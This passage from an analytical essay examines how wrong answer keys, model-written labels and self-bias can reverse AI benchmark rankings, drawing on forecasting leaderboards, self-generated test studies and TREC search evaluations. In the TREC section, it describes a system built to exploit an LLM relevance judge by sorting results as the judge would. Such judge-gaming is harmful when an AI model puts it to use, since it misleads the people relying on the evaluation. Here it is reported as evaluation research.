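The Brier score works the same way, since a wrong label adds $2t-1$ to the penalty of an agent that gave probability $t$ to the true outcome. Let $\bar t_i$ be agent $i$'s average $t$ on the mislabelled questions. Lower scores are better, so agent 1's lead is $B_2-B_1$, and

$$B_2^{\text{rec}}-B_1^{\text{rec}}=(B_2-B_1)-2\varepsilon\,(\bar t_1-\bar t_2)$$

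The order reverses when the last term is larger than the true lead. These equations hold exactly for any set of yes/no questions, whatever caused the errors. If the mislabelled questions are a random sample, the expected difference between the agents on those questions equals their overall difference, and the accuracy equation gives the same factor, $1-2\varepsilon$, as for independent errors.

Suppose agent A answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, agent B answers 780 correctly, and the resolver mislabels 50. If A is right on 40 of those 50 and B on 39, the recorded scores are 770 and 752, and A keeps nearly all of its lead. If A is right on 30 and B on 15, the recorded scores are 790 and 800, so B ranks first even though the true scores and the error rate are the same.

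Two agents can differ by at most 100 points on the mislabelled questions, so the recorded gap between them can be off by at most $2\varepsilon$, which is ten points when 5% of labels are wrong. The table gives the difference on the mislabelled questions at which the two agents tie. Any larger difference reverses their order.

| True lead | 1% of labels wrong | 2% wrong | 5% wrong | 10% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
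| 1 point | 50 points | 25 points | 10 points | 5 points |
| 2 points | 100 points | 50 points | 20 points | 10 points |
| 5 points | impossible | impossible | 50 points | 25 points |

A one-point lead is safe from every pattern of errors only if fewer than 0.5% of the labels are wrong, and a two-point lead only if fewer than 1% are. Few answer keys are likely to be that accurate, since even in popular test sets labelled without today's models, an average of at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong.

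A leaderboard shows the recorded lead rather than the true one, but the same thresholds apply. When A leads by two points on the leaderboard and 5% of the labels are wrong, B is the better agent if its true score on the mislabelled questions is more than 20 points higher than A's.

### A key written by a weaker model

In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (2025), Dorner, Nastl and Hardt prove that using a model's labels as the answer key can completely reverse a ranking of yes/no classifiers. Their result applies when every classifier is "strictly better" than the model, meaning that it correctly answers every question the model gets right and some that the model gets wrong.

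Suppose the key is right on 80% of questions and every ranked model answers those correctly. Scores then differ only on the other 20%, where a model earns a mark only by giving the same wrong answer as the key. If all the models' errors match the key's, a model with a true accuracy of 82% gives the key's wrong answer on 18% of all questions and scores 98%. A model with 88% scores 92%, one with 95% scores 85%, and a perfect model scores 80%. Under these assumptions, if the key's accuracy is $c$ and model $i$'s true accuracy is $a_i$, the recorded score is $c+(1-a_i)$, which falls as true accuracy rises.

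In this extreme case of the reversal identity, the whole true gap comes from the mislabelled questions, so the difference on those questions is the true gap divided by $\varepsilon$. Multiplying that difference by $2\varepsilon$ gives twice the true gap. Subtracting this from the true gap leaves a recorded gap of the same size in the opposite direction.

Dorner and colleagues also ask how far people can trust a ranking when they know only how often a judge's marks agree with the correct ones. If the agreement rate is $r$, a share $1-r$ of the marks are wrong. These errors could all raise one model's score and all lower another's, so two models are certain to be in the right order only if their scores differ by more than $2(1-r)$, which is ten percentage points at 95% agreement. Because leading models often differ by only a few points, they conclude that agreement would have to be above 99%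 for every model to guarantee the order.

For yes/no questions, $1-r$ is the error rate, so this bound is the same as $2\varepsilon$. On multiple-choice questions, agreement can be higher than the accuracy of the key, because a model that chose C is still correctly marked wrong if the key gives B when the answer is A.

The bound is a worst case, and many rankings will stay the same at far lower agreement. In one experiment, Dorner and colleagues scored models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, using a key that gave the right answer only 60% of the time and a random wrong option otherwise. The order of the models stayed almost exactly the same.

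Keys written by real models did much worse despite being more accurate. GPT-4 was right on 84% of MMLU. The researchers used its answers to rank Claude Sonnet and invented versions of Claude Sonnet, which they made by correcting some of Claude's wrong answers. The resulting ranking was heavily distorted. Under GPT-4's key, a corrected answer gains a mark if GPT-4 also had the right answer, but loses one if GPT-4 had made the same mistake as Claude.

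The other demonstration used only real models. Llama-3-70B, which answered 79% of the exam correctly, supplied the answer key used to grade the ten models that led the HELM leaderboard in July 2024. Their ranking changed a great deal but did not fully reverse. Llama was one of the ten, so it scored 100% on its own key. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results demonstrate the mechanism but don't measure how current models would fare.

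The 60% key also shows why a common robustness check, flipping the judge's labels at random, can be falsely reassuring. Random flips reproduce the kind of error that rankings by accuracy withstand best. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), which compares models' safety and cultural sensitivity across countries, tests its ranking this way in 1,000 simulations. The rank correlation with the original order averaged between 0.933 and 0.975, where 1 means no change. The paper rightly adds that this doesn't rule out systematic bias.

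### How much of this applies to forecasting

Forecasting questions usually have two possible answers, as the full-reversal result requires. But forecasters are very unlikely to be right on every question the resolver gets right, because when something unlikely happens, even an excellent forecaster will have given it a probability below 50%. The resolver may label 95% of the questions correctly, a rate no agent could match on hard questions about the future.

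The correctly labelled questions therefore still rank the agents in the right order. On the mislabelled questions, the order by accuracy is always exactly backwards, because every right answer counts as wrong. The overall ranking depends on which group contributes the larger gap between agents. In the full-reversal result, the correctly labelled questions contribute no gap because every model gets them right.

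That is closer to true of an exam that the best models have nearly mastered. Suppose 3% of the key is wrong and two models are right wherever the key is right. If their true accuracies are 99% and 98%, and their wrong answers match the key's, they score 98% and 99%, so the less accurate model ranks higher. Forecasting has no comparable ceiling as long as the questions remain uncertain.

A forecasting benchmark can rank agents correctly overall but in the wrong order on one topic. In the earlier example, where all the key's errors fall on database questions, the error rate is 4% overall but 40% on that topic. A true lead of ten points on the topic disappears if the better agent did 12.5 points better on the mislabelled questions, whereas no pattern of errors could erase a ten-point lead over the whole set. Someone choosing an agent to monitor sanctions notices would need the ranking for that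 topic, which is the one the errors make wrong.

### The FutureSearch leaderboard

The FutureSearch ranking is a useful test case because Gemini 3 Pro came first and also supplied the three regular resolvers. The break-even difference in the table compares each model with the one ranked just below it. The two are truly tied if the lower model put that much more probability on the true outcome than the higher one did, on average over the mislabelled questions. The difference equals the higher model's lead divided by $2\varepsilon$.

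| Forecasting model | Research by | Brier score (95% interval) | Lead over next model | Break-even, 5% wrong | Break-even, 2% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | 0.134 (0.123 to 0.146) | 0.015 | 15 points | 37.5 points |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 0.149 (0.141 to 0.157) | 0.006 | 6 points | 15 points |
| GPT-5 Mini | GPT-5 | 0.155 (0.146 to 0.163) | 0.010 | 10 points | 25 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.165 (0.155 to 0.176) | 0.014 | 14 points | 35 points |
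| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.179 (0.168 to 0.191) | | | |

Sampling error is unlikely to explain the top of this table. The intervals for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 overlap slightly, but the models answered the same questions. When Bosse and colleagues resampled the questions 10,000 times, Gemini 3 Pro came first every time and GPT-5 beat GPT-5 Mini in 99.1% of the samples, although resampling can't detect wrong labels.

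If 5% of the answers are wrong, about 75 questions are mislabelled. GPT-5 would rank above Gemini 3 Pro with correct answers only if, on those questions, it gave the true outcome over 15 percentage points more probability on average than Gemini did. For example, it might have given an average of 46% to events that the resolvers missed, while Gemini gave them 30%. At a 2% error rate, about 30 questions would be mislabelled, and the difference would have to be over 37 points.

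The lower rate, 2.1%, is probably closer to the truth here, because it is the audit's error rate on questions that have a true outcome, and the identity covers only those. With the same uniform prior as before, the 95% interval runs from about 0.6% to 7.2%. At the upper end, wrong labels could account for Gemini's lead if GPT-5 had done only about ten points better than Gemini on the mislabelled questions. If the error rate is below 0.75%, no pattern of wrong labels could account for the lead.

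A difference of 37 points seems unlikely. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 both forecast from GPT-5's research, so their forecasts could differ only because the models interpreted it differently. The five models' average forecasts over the whole set were also within about five points of one another. But averages can hide large differences on particular questions, so a gap of 10 or 15 points is still possible on the few that the resolvers got wrong.

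GPT-5's lead of 0.006 over GPT-5 Mini is much less secure. To erase that lead, Mini needs to have done only six points better on the mislabelled questions at a 5% error rate, or 15 points better at 2%. Because the recorded scores are rounded, the true difference between them could be anywhere from 0.005 to 0.007, which puts the break-even difference between five and seven points at the 5% error rate. Neither model helped to resolve the questions, so there is no particular reason to expect that the errors favoured GPT-5, but a modest accidental pattern would be enough to produce a lead this small.

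If the labels favoured Google's models in general, that bias would not explain every gap in the table. GPT-5 Mini beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by 0.010, and without the bias its lead would be larger.

This sensitivity calculation gives the size of the difference needed to reverse the ranking, but it is not evidence that such a difference exists. The wrong labels could just as well have hurt Gemini 3 Pro, in which case its true lead is larger than 0.015.

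Neither the paper by Bosse and colleagues nor FutureSearch's own summary of the study discusses Gemini 3 Pro's double role. When discussing the accuracy of the labels, the paper warns that voting among several agents can't entirely eliminate failures that models share. It doesn't apply this warning to the ranking, which it treats as evidence that the questions reward more capable models. That conclusion doesn't depend only on first place, since GPT-5 also beat GPT-5 Mini, and Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Gemini 2.5 Flash.

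FutureSearch could narrow the uncertainty without checking any more labels. With 1,494 scored questions, wrong labels would eliminate a lead of 0.015 only if the two models' forecasts on those questions differed by a total of about 1,120 percentage points. That could be the 19 labels of the earlier example, with differences of 60 points each, or 37 labels with differences of 30 points. The company could sort the questions by how far the two forecasts differ in the leader's favour, then find the smallest number of wrong labels that would reverse the order. If that number were well above the likely total of wrong labels, Gemini's first place would be safe.

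Wrong labels may also have led the study to understate the benefit of extra research. Bosse and colleagues had GPT-5 research and forecast several smaller questions related to each of 500 randomly chosen questions. Adding this material to what Gemini 3 Pro could read improved its Brier score from 0.141 to 0.132. The break-even difference is nine points if 5% of labels are wrong. Gemini 3 Pro made both sets of forecasts, so the effect of any general resemblance to the resolvers should largely cancel out. But the extra research may have turned up events that the resolvers missed, in which case the wrong labels would have penalised the improved forecasts.

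### Questions that should have been annulled

Missed annulments need a separate formula. Suppose a share $u$ of the questions should have been removed, the leader is ahead by $G$ on the valid ones, and it is ahead by $D$ on the others, as measured against whatever the resolver recorded. Then

$$G_{\text{rec}}=(1-u)\,G+u\,D$$

The average difference $D$ is between −1 and 1. A missed annulment can therefore shift the total by at most half as much as an ordinary wrong label, which replaces a score with its opposite.

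FutureSearch's audit suggests that about 2% of the recorded YES and NO labels belong to questions of this kind. For these questions alone to have reversed the ranking of Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, Gemini's Brier score on them would have to be better by more than 0.75. If the resolver had recorded NO, that would require average forecasts of, for example, 24% from Gemini and 90% from GPT-5, which is hardly credible for two models given the same research. For GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini, the required difference is 0.30, which average forecasts of 24% and 60% would produce.

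The two kinds of error can add up, though. Suppose 2% of the labels are wrong, and on those questions GPT-5 gave the correct answer 25 percentage points more probability than Gemini did. The errors then improve Gemini's score relative to GPT-5's by 0.010. If another 2% of questions should have been annulled, and Gemini's Brier score on them is better by 0.25, Gemini gains another 0.005. The total, 0.015, equals Gemini's lead. This combination is more likely when the resolver always records an answer, because an agent that reads the rules similarly may predict which answer it will record.

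### Where reversals are most likely

The risk grows as agents become better than the key at the questions in dispute. Kim and colleagues found that using a model's answers as an exam key lowered the scores of more accurate models. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) describes a similar problem with image benchmarks that keep the pictures models fail to classify. This filter also keeps mislabeled pictures, because a model that identifies them correctly is marked wrong. For the best of 103 models, 51% of apparent errors were on images with no correct answer among the accepted ones. The paper suggests that the problem may affect strong models most, because they make fewer real mistakes. A forecasting benchmark that keeps only questions earlier agents got wrong could have the same problem.

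The risk is greater when the resolver and an agent belong to the same model family, if that leads them to make the same mistakes. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), six models forecast more than 1,100 prediction-market events from after their training data ended. The average correlation between the squared errors of two models was 0.75 among the four Claude models, compared with 0.53 between Claude models and the two Qwen models. Both figures are high partly because all the models faced the same outcomes. The two Qwen models had a correlation of only 0.56 with each other, so a shared developer doesn't always make much difference.

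These are correlations between forecasters, and a resolver from the same family may not share the forecasters' mistakes. If it does, the effect can be large. For example, if 5% of labels are wrong and a related agent puts 20 percentage points less than its rival on the true outcome of those questions, the wrong labels improve its score by 0.02 relative to the rival's. That is more than Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.

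When a model grades agents' work instead of resolving questions, its error rate can vary from agent to agent. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis of three judges that decided whether web-browsing agents had completed their tasks. The judges recognised 84% to 88% of successes among the shortest runs but only 18% to 48% among the longest, although length may not be the cause of the difference.

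Suppose agent A succeeds on 60 of 100 tasks, with 30 of those successes in long runs and 30 in short runs, and agent B succeeds on 50, all in short runs. A judge that recognises 85% of short successes and 35% of long ones, and never passes a failure, credits A with 36 successes on average and B with 42.5. This reversal can happen even if the judge does not know which agent it is grading. Ameur and colleagues show that a standard correction using one set of error rates for all agents can leave the ranking reversed. The corrected order of two agents is wrong exactly when the remaining bias favours the weaker agent by more than the true gap between them.

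Small leads are easier to reverse, but agents with similar scores often give similar forecasts too, which limits how much wrong labels can change the gap between their scores. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) compares seven models that forecast football matches. Their Brier scores, calculated over home wins, draws and away wins, range only from 0.506 to 0.546, and the probabilities they assigned had an average correlation of 0.943. If two agents' forecasts never differ by more than three percentage points, a 5% error rate in the labels can't change the gap between their yes/no Brier scores by more than 0.003. Errors at that rate couldn't reverse a lead of 0.006 between those two agents, but they could between agents that often disagree strongly.

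Wrong labels distort a ranking most, per question, when they fall on questions where the agents disagree. Suppose two agents give the same answers to 900 of 1,000 questions, and on the other 100, A is right 55 times and B 45 times, so A leads by one percentage point. Six wrong labels among A's 55 would put B ahead by 51 to 49, while any number among the 900 shared answers would leave the gap unchanged. The questions agents disagree on may well be prone to such errors, since obscure evidence or unclear wording can cause both the disagreement and a mistake by the resolver. An audit of 100 questions drawn at random from all 1,000 would have about a 53% chance of missing all six.

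## Models ranked on tests they wrote and labelled

If a model tends to repeat its own mistakes, it should do better on a test whose answers it supplied than on one with answers from another source. This advantage is called self-bias, and it can also come from writing the questions or grading the answers. Two studies measured it by having several models write tests and then take one another's tests.

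### Seven models as writers and test-takers

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, had seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, each write and label tests of mathematics and language understanding. All seven took every test, along with two established ones whose answers came from people. Raw scores can't be compared across tests of different difficulty, so the researchers divided each model's score $s_i$ by the average score $\bar s$ of a reference group on the same test. Self-bias is the difference between two such ratios:

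$$\text{self-bias}_i=\frac{s_i(\text{own test})}{\bar s(\text{own test})}-\frac{s_i(\text{human-made test})}{\bar s(\text{human-made test})}$$

A model that scores 77% on its own test, where the group averages 70%, has a ratio of 1.10. If it scores the group average on the human-made test, its self-bias is 0.10.

The seven models' self-bias averaged 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. If the group's average score were 70%, those biases would equal about seven and four percentage points, enough to reorder many leaderboards.

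The figures for individual models are less reliable. Some models did relatively badly on nearly all the model-written tests, and Yuan and colleagues suspected that these models had seen the human-made questions in training. A statistical check found signs of this for two of the seven models in mathematics and four in language understanding. Seeing the questions in training inflates a model's ratio on the human-made test, which hides some of its self-bias.

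The averages don't have this problem, because on any shared test the ratios average exactly 1 across the reference group, which here was the same seven models. If prior exposure raised one model's ratio, it lowered the others' by the same total amount. The figure of 0.103 therefore means that a model scored, on average, about 10% above the group average on its own mathematics test.

### Topic, wording and wrong labels

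A model might choose topics it is good at, phrase questions in a way that suits it, or put its own mistakes into the answer key. To separate these causes, Yuan and colleagues let the model control one part of the test at a time.

| What the model supplied | What came from elsewhere | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | Nothing | 0.103 | 0.058 |
| Labels | Questions written by people | 0.092 | 0.055 |
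| Choice of questions | Wording and labels from o3-mini | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Wording | Questions and labels from people | 0.021 | 0.006 |

The paper puts the contribution of wrong labels at about 67% in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. These are shares of the sum of the three parts, which is larger than the total self-bias (0.137 against 0.103 in mathematics). The parts evidently overlap, so the percentages are not an exact breakdown, but wrong labels contribute the most whether their share is taken of the sum or of the total.

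The estimates of topic bias are the least reliable. Measuring it required people to rephrase and label every model's questions, which was impractical, so OpenAI's o3-mini did this instead. Two of the seven models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, also come from OpenAI. If o3-mini makes the same mistakes as these two models, some of their label bias will be counted as topic bias.

A wrong label can favour the model that wrote it. Suppose a model writes a question about a coat that costs $80 after a 20% discount and asks for the original price. The correct answer is $100, but the model adds 20% to $80 and records $96. When it takes the test, it makes the same mistake and is marked correct, while a better model that answers $100 is marked wrong.

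Yuan and colleagues also prove that self-labelling raises expected scores on average. In their proof, model $i$ gives answer $y$ with probability $p_i(y)$, whether it is writing the key or taking the test. For $T$ models, the average gain from using one's own key instead of that of a randomly chosen member of the group is

$$\frac{1}{2T^2}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}\sum_{y}\bigl(p_i(y)-p_j(y)\bigr)^2$$

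This is never negative, and it grows as the models' answers diverge. The formula doesn't include the correct answer. If model A answers YES 90% of the time and model B 30%, A matches its own key 82% of the time and B matches its own 58%, but each matches the other's key only 34% of the time.

The result holds for the group's average but not for every model. A model that answers YES 60% of the time matches its own key 52% of the time, but it would match 60% of the key from a model that always answers YES. A less consistent model can therefore score higher on a more consistent model's key than on its own.

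### When the writer also grades

Some tasks, such as translation, have no single right answer, so someone has to rate the results. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 mainly on translation between English and languages in which the models are less proficient, such as Bemba and Aymara. Each model wrote 200 texts per language direction, all three translated them, and the model that wrote the texts rated the translations from 1 to 6. The researchers converted the ratings to ranks and defined a model's self-bias as the average rank it gave itself minus the average rank the other two gave it, so a negative number means the model favoured itself.

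Over the four directions into English, each model came first on its own test, so someone who had only one of the three tests would have chosen the model that wrote it. Claude's average rank was 1.12 on its own test, 1.56 on Gemini's and 1.78 on GPT-4.1's, and it came last on both of the others' tests. However, Gemini showed no self-bias on translation from Kurdish.

The researchers isolated the effect of writing by having an independent scoring program rate the translations, and the effect of grading by using texts written by people.

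| Role of the model | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing only | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Grading only | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |
| Writing and grading | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the biases from writing and grading compound. For all three models, the combined bias was significantly larger than the bias from writing alone. But only Claude's combined bias was larger than its bias from grading alone, while Gemini's and GPT-4.1's were smaller. Xu and colleagues warn that the grading-only figures aren't directly comparable because they come from different texts.

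Part of the writing effect came from the choice of texts. When the models had to supply a reference translation along with each text, they produced texts that were easier to translate. They also used repetitive phrases of their own in languages they were weaker in. Gemini got stuck repeating itself in about 22% of its texts, GPT-4.1 in 6% and Claude in none. In one Aymara text about mobile phones, Gemini repeated a word dozens of times, then translated the passage into normal English.

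The study covers only three leading models, and it uses the other models' rankings, which are also biased, as a substitute for true quality. If one of the three is the best translator, the other two will still tend to rank themselves above it, so the measure will count some of its deserved lead as self-bias.

The choice of languages probably makes the effect look larger than it would be in English. When the models wrote English texts for translation into Bemba or Aymara, self-bias was no more than about 0.15 in either direction. The paper also tested chatbot prompts. In English and Korean, self-bias on these was near zero for Gemini and Claude but about −0.2 for GPT-4.1, much the same as in Bemba, although the paper describes self-bias in both languages as near zero.

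The three models' tests agreed much more on how to rank the weaker models. On Bemba, all three ranked Gemma 3 above Mistral Large and Mistral Large above Qwen 3. A model's test may therefore be useful for ranking other systems, even if its ranking of the model that wrote it shouldn't be trusted.

### Mixing writers and correcting labels

Yuan and colleagues tried several remedies. To broaden the topics, each writer drew on a list pooled from all the writers. In cross-paraphrasing, a randomly chosen model rephrased each question. In label calibration, the writer chose the label again after it received the other models' answers and reasoning. They then mixed questions from several writers into one test, first in equal shares and then with larger shares for some writers. The table gives average self-bias and includes a third subject, commonsense reasoning.

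| Remedy | Mathematics | Language understanding | Commonsense reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.121 | 0.080 | 0.110 |
| Pooled topics only | 0.118 | 0.075 | 0.106 |
| Cross-paraphrasing only | 0.107 | 0.076 | 0.111 |
| Label calibration only | 0.111 | 0.058 | 0.102 |
| All three | 0.100 | 0.052 | 0.093 |
| All three, writers mixed equally | 0.022 | 0.008 | 0.018 |
| All three, writers weighted | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

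Although wrong labels were the largest source of self-bias, label calibration removed only about a quarter of the bias in language understanding and less than a tenth in the other two subjects. The model that wrote each test still decided the final labels, and their accuracy, as judged by o3-mini, rose only from 87.7% to 89.2%.

Mixing questions from several models accounted for most of the reduction in self-bias, largely through dilution. If a model has a self-bias of 0.10 on its own questions and wrote a third of the test, its self-bias on the whole test should be about 0.033. With three writers, the measured figure was 0.031. With seven writers, dilution alone would leave 0.014, and the measured figure was 0.008. Increasing the number of questions per subtopic from 50 to 200 left the bias of an equal mixture unchanged at 0.021.

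The weighting step compares the models' scores on each writer's test with their scores on the mixed test. Writers whose results agree better with the mixture get a larger share, and the calculation repeats until the shares settle. Weighting hardly helped with three writers (0.030 instead of 0.031) and helped slightly more with seven (0.005 instead of 0.008). If most writers make the same mistake, however, the one that gets it right will agree less with the mixture and lose weight.

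Across the three subjects and two methods of writing tests, the full set of remedies cut average self-bias from 0.113 to 0.009. It also raised the correlation between models' scores on the generated tests and on human-made ones from 0.655 to 0.833, but used about 30% more tokens.

Individual models' scores can be unfair even when the average self-bias is near zero. Once the writers share a test, one model's gain in relative score is another's loss, so biases can cancel in the average. The higher correlation with scores on human-made questions is better evidence of improvement, but several models had probably seen those questions, so a fair test should produce somewhat different scores. The comparison also used 16 models of very different strength, and a high correlation across such a group is weak evidence about the order of the top two.

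Xu and colleagues compared the 50 most varied of each model's 200 texts with the 50 most repetitive. The varied texts reduced the writing bias of all three models, in GPT-4.1's case from −0.296 to −0.195. When GPT-4.1 also graded, however, its bias barely changed (−0.280 to −0.265), since more varied texts don't correct bias in the grading.

### Tests where the writer doesn't decide the answer

If wrong labels cause most self-bias, it should be small when the correct answer doesn't depend on the answer given by the model that wrote the test. Most of the evidence supports this.

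In *Synthetic Hospital* (2026), a benchmark of invented patient records, the correct answers come from a structured database of medical relationships, and the model Kimi 2.5 wrote only the text. The researchers had GPT 5.3 rewrite the records of 100 patients without changing any answers. Kimi did no worse overall on the rewritten records. On one task, finding relevant passages, all four models did worse on the GPT version, and GPT 5.3 dropped the most. The check is weak because it covers only four models. The paper describes the models' order as preserved on the other three tasks, but the reported rank correlation of 0.8 means that two neighbouring models swapped places.

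Programming tests can check answers by running the code. *DevBench* (Kumarappan, Golnari and colleagues, 2026) used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek to write 1,800 code-completion tasks, including the hidden checks that decide whether an answer passes. Models did not do significantly better on tasks written by their own family, and the rankings from the three writers' tasks correlated with one another at 0.91 or higher. However, human reviewers had removed poor tasks, and the writers were older than the models they helped to rank, so the study doesn't quite show what happens when a model is ranked on a test it wrote.

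In *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026), one model plants a fault in a text, such as an off-topic sentence, and other models have to find it. Four models wrote such tests, and no model came first on a test written by a member of its own family. *RoleConflictBench* (2025) likewise found no advantage for GPT-4.1 on scenarios it had written. When *EpiQAL* (2026), a benchmark of epidemiology questions, replaced its Qwen question writer with DeepSeek, the order of 13 models stayed much the same, with rank correlations of 0.86 and 0.81 on two sets of questions. That check used only 50 articles per set, and the paper calls it preliminary.

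### What would remain in forecasting

Events determine the answer to a forecasting question, so the question writer can't put a mistaken belief about the outcome into the answer key. The resolver can introduce such an error, but mainly when it fails to find out what happened. The self-labelling proof assumes that a model uses the same beliefs to write the key and to answer the questions, but a resolver can normally look up the result. Most of the label bias that Yuan and colleagues measured should therefore disappear for well-documented events.

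The advantage for the resolver's own model can return when evidence is missing or ambiguous and the resolver records the outcome it would have expected. Suppose a search fails on 5% of questions, the resolver records NO for all of them, and a fifth of those events happened. Then 1% of all labels are wrong. If the resolver's model had forecast 20% for the missed events and a rival had forecast 40%, the errors improve its Brier score by 0.004 relative to the rival's. That is two-thirds of GPT-5's lead over GPT-5 Mini in the FutureSearch ranking, but less than a third of Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.

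Wording is probably a minor concern for forecasting questions in English, since it had little effect even in the exam study. The choice of questions could matter more, but it might hurt the model that writes them instead of helping it. A model told to set a numerical threshold where the outcome is most uncertain will tend to choose the point where its own forecast is near 50%. A better-informed rival that correctly puts the chance at 70% can then expect a better Brier score (0.21 against 0.25). Nobody seems to have tested for this effect, and news that arrives between writing and forecasting would weaken it.

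Grading bias doesn't arise on yes/no questions, because software can compute the score once there is a label. It could affect open-ended questions, where a model matches forecasts to the recorded answers. But matching depends less on taste than rating a translation from 1 to 6 does, so the bias is likely to be smaller than in the translation study.

The part of self-bias that comes from labelling would be fairly easy to measure on an existing forecasting benchmark. Bosse and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 only as a tiebreaker, and their leaderboard contains no Anthropic models. If Opus resolved all 1,499 questions by itself, they could score the same forecasts against both the original answer key and Opus's, and see how much of Gemini 3 Pro's lead depended on Gemini's labels. Any change in the lead would come from the questions on which the two keys differ.

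## Rankings compared before and after the labels were checked

Nobody seems to have published a ranking of the same forecasting agents under two independently made answer keys. Researchers have done this for search engines, image classifiers, coding agents and database agents, and their comparisons show how much a ranking shifts when the labels change.

### Search engines under human and model labels

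TREC, a yearly evaluation of search engines organised by the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology, traditionally has people decide which documents are relevant to each query. In one of its 2024 contests, each system returned 100 passages for each of 301 queries, but people judged the results for only 27 queries. A second set of labels came from UMBRELA, a tool that uses a model to grade each passage.

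Upadhyay and colleagues ranked 75 systems using the manual labels and again using the model labels. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.89, and they concluded that model labels could replace manual ones. Clarke and Dietz disagree in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (2024). They point out that some of the 75 systems were so much worse than the rest that any evaluation could separate them. When they left out the bottom 15, tau fell to 0.84.

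Including the weakest systems raises tau. If there are no ties, the share of pairs that the two rankings put in opposite orders is (1 − τ)/2. For all 75 systems, that is 5.5% of 2,775 pairs, or about 153. For the top 60, it is 8% of 1,770 pairs, or about 142. The 15 weakest systems therefore add 1,005 pairs but only about ten disagreements, and most of those pairs would have been easy to order with almost any labels.

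Among the top 20 systems, tau was only 0.51, so about 47 of the 190 pairs of systems were in opposite order under the two sets of labels. The system ranked first under the model labels was fifth under the human labels, and the one ranked first under the human labels was sixth under the model labels.

UMBRELA may not have caused all of this. With only 27 queries, a second group of human judges would probably have reordered some of the best systems too. Clarke and Dietz also chose the top 20 systems by human score, so most pairs are hard to separate. But model judges do seem to be weak at separating close systems. In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025) tested them on data from TREC's 2019 and 2020 contests and found that they had trouble detecting small differences between systems, even statistically significant ones.

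Clarke's team also entered a system designed to exploit model judging. It pooled the top 20 documents from 15 preliminary searches, had GPT-4o grade them and compare the best in pairs, and submitted them in the resulting order. The system came fifth under UMBRELA's labels and 28th under the human labels.

### When every system uses the judge

A developer could also use UMBRELA's passage grades to sort results as the last step of a search engine. Clarke and Dietz simulated every participant doing this. They re-sorted each system's passages by UMBRELA's grades, then scored the results once with UMBRELA's labels and once with the human ones.

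| Systems compared | Tau, original systems | Tau, after re-sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |

Among the top 60, the share of pairs in opposite orders rose from 8% to 18%. Among the top five, tau was −0.40, meaning seven of the ten pairs were reversed, though ten pairs are too few to prove much. UMBRELA's labels also inflated the scores. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 with them on nDCG, a measure from 0 to 1 that rewards putting the most relevant passages first, but only between 0.68 and 0.72 with human labels.

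The re-sorting also improved the systems' scores under the human labels, so developers have a good reason to use the judge even if they don't intend to game the test. Once they do, its labels can no longer measure how good the results are, because every system already ranks the passages as the judge would.

The simulation is more extreme than anything likely in forecasting. The search systems used the same labels that were later used to score them, while a forecasting agent can't see the resolver's label in advance and can only share some of its tendencies. Studies of search engines have found a bias in this milder case too. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (Meng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) used eight re-ranking models as judges and had each one score all eight. The judges rated their own model highest, followed by others from the same family. Balog and colleagues found that model judges favour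 search systems that use language models for ranking.

### The case for model labels

Model labels are fast and cheap, and they often produce rankings close to those from human labels. In five earlier TREC contests with 35 to 63 entries each, Meng and colleagues found a tau of 0.85 to 0.95 between the rankings from UMBRELA's labels and those from human labels on a measure that covers the first 100 results. Tau was 0.77 to 0.87 on a measure that depends only on the position of the first relevant result. This second measure is probably more fragile because one wrong label can change a query's whole score.

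Human labels can also be worse than a model's. Microsoft has used models alongside expert human labellers to label Bing search results since late 2022. According to the review by Balog and colleagues, Microsoft's researchers found the models' labels substantially better than outside contractors' labels and regularly compare the models' labels with those from trained assessors.

*NORMASTCU* (Fernandes, Castro and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence for using model labels. Four auditors at Brazil's federal audit court, working independently, and three models graded the same 812 pairs of a query and a legal document. The models consistently gave higher grades than the auditors, and their agreement with the auditors was only fair to moderate (0.32 to 0.53 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Yet when the models' labels were used to rank 15 search systems, the rankings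 often had a tau above 0.90 with the ranking from the auditors' combined labels. In some cases a model's ranking was closer to the combined ranking than an individual auditor's was.

The mediocre labels probably gave a good ranking because they were too generous to all systems equally, which raises scores without changing the order much. The result held for measures that give more credit for relevant documents near the top of the list. Agreement was weaker on precision and recall, which only count how many relevant documents appear in the first ten results. With 46 queries, the uncertainty was large enough that tau could in some cases be below 0.90.

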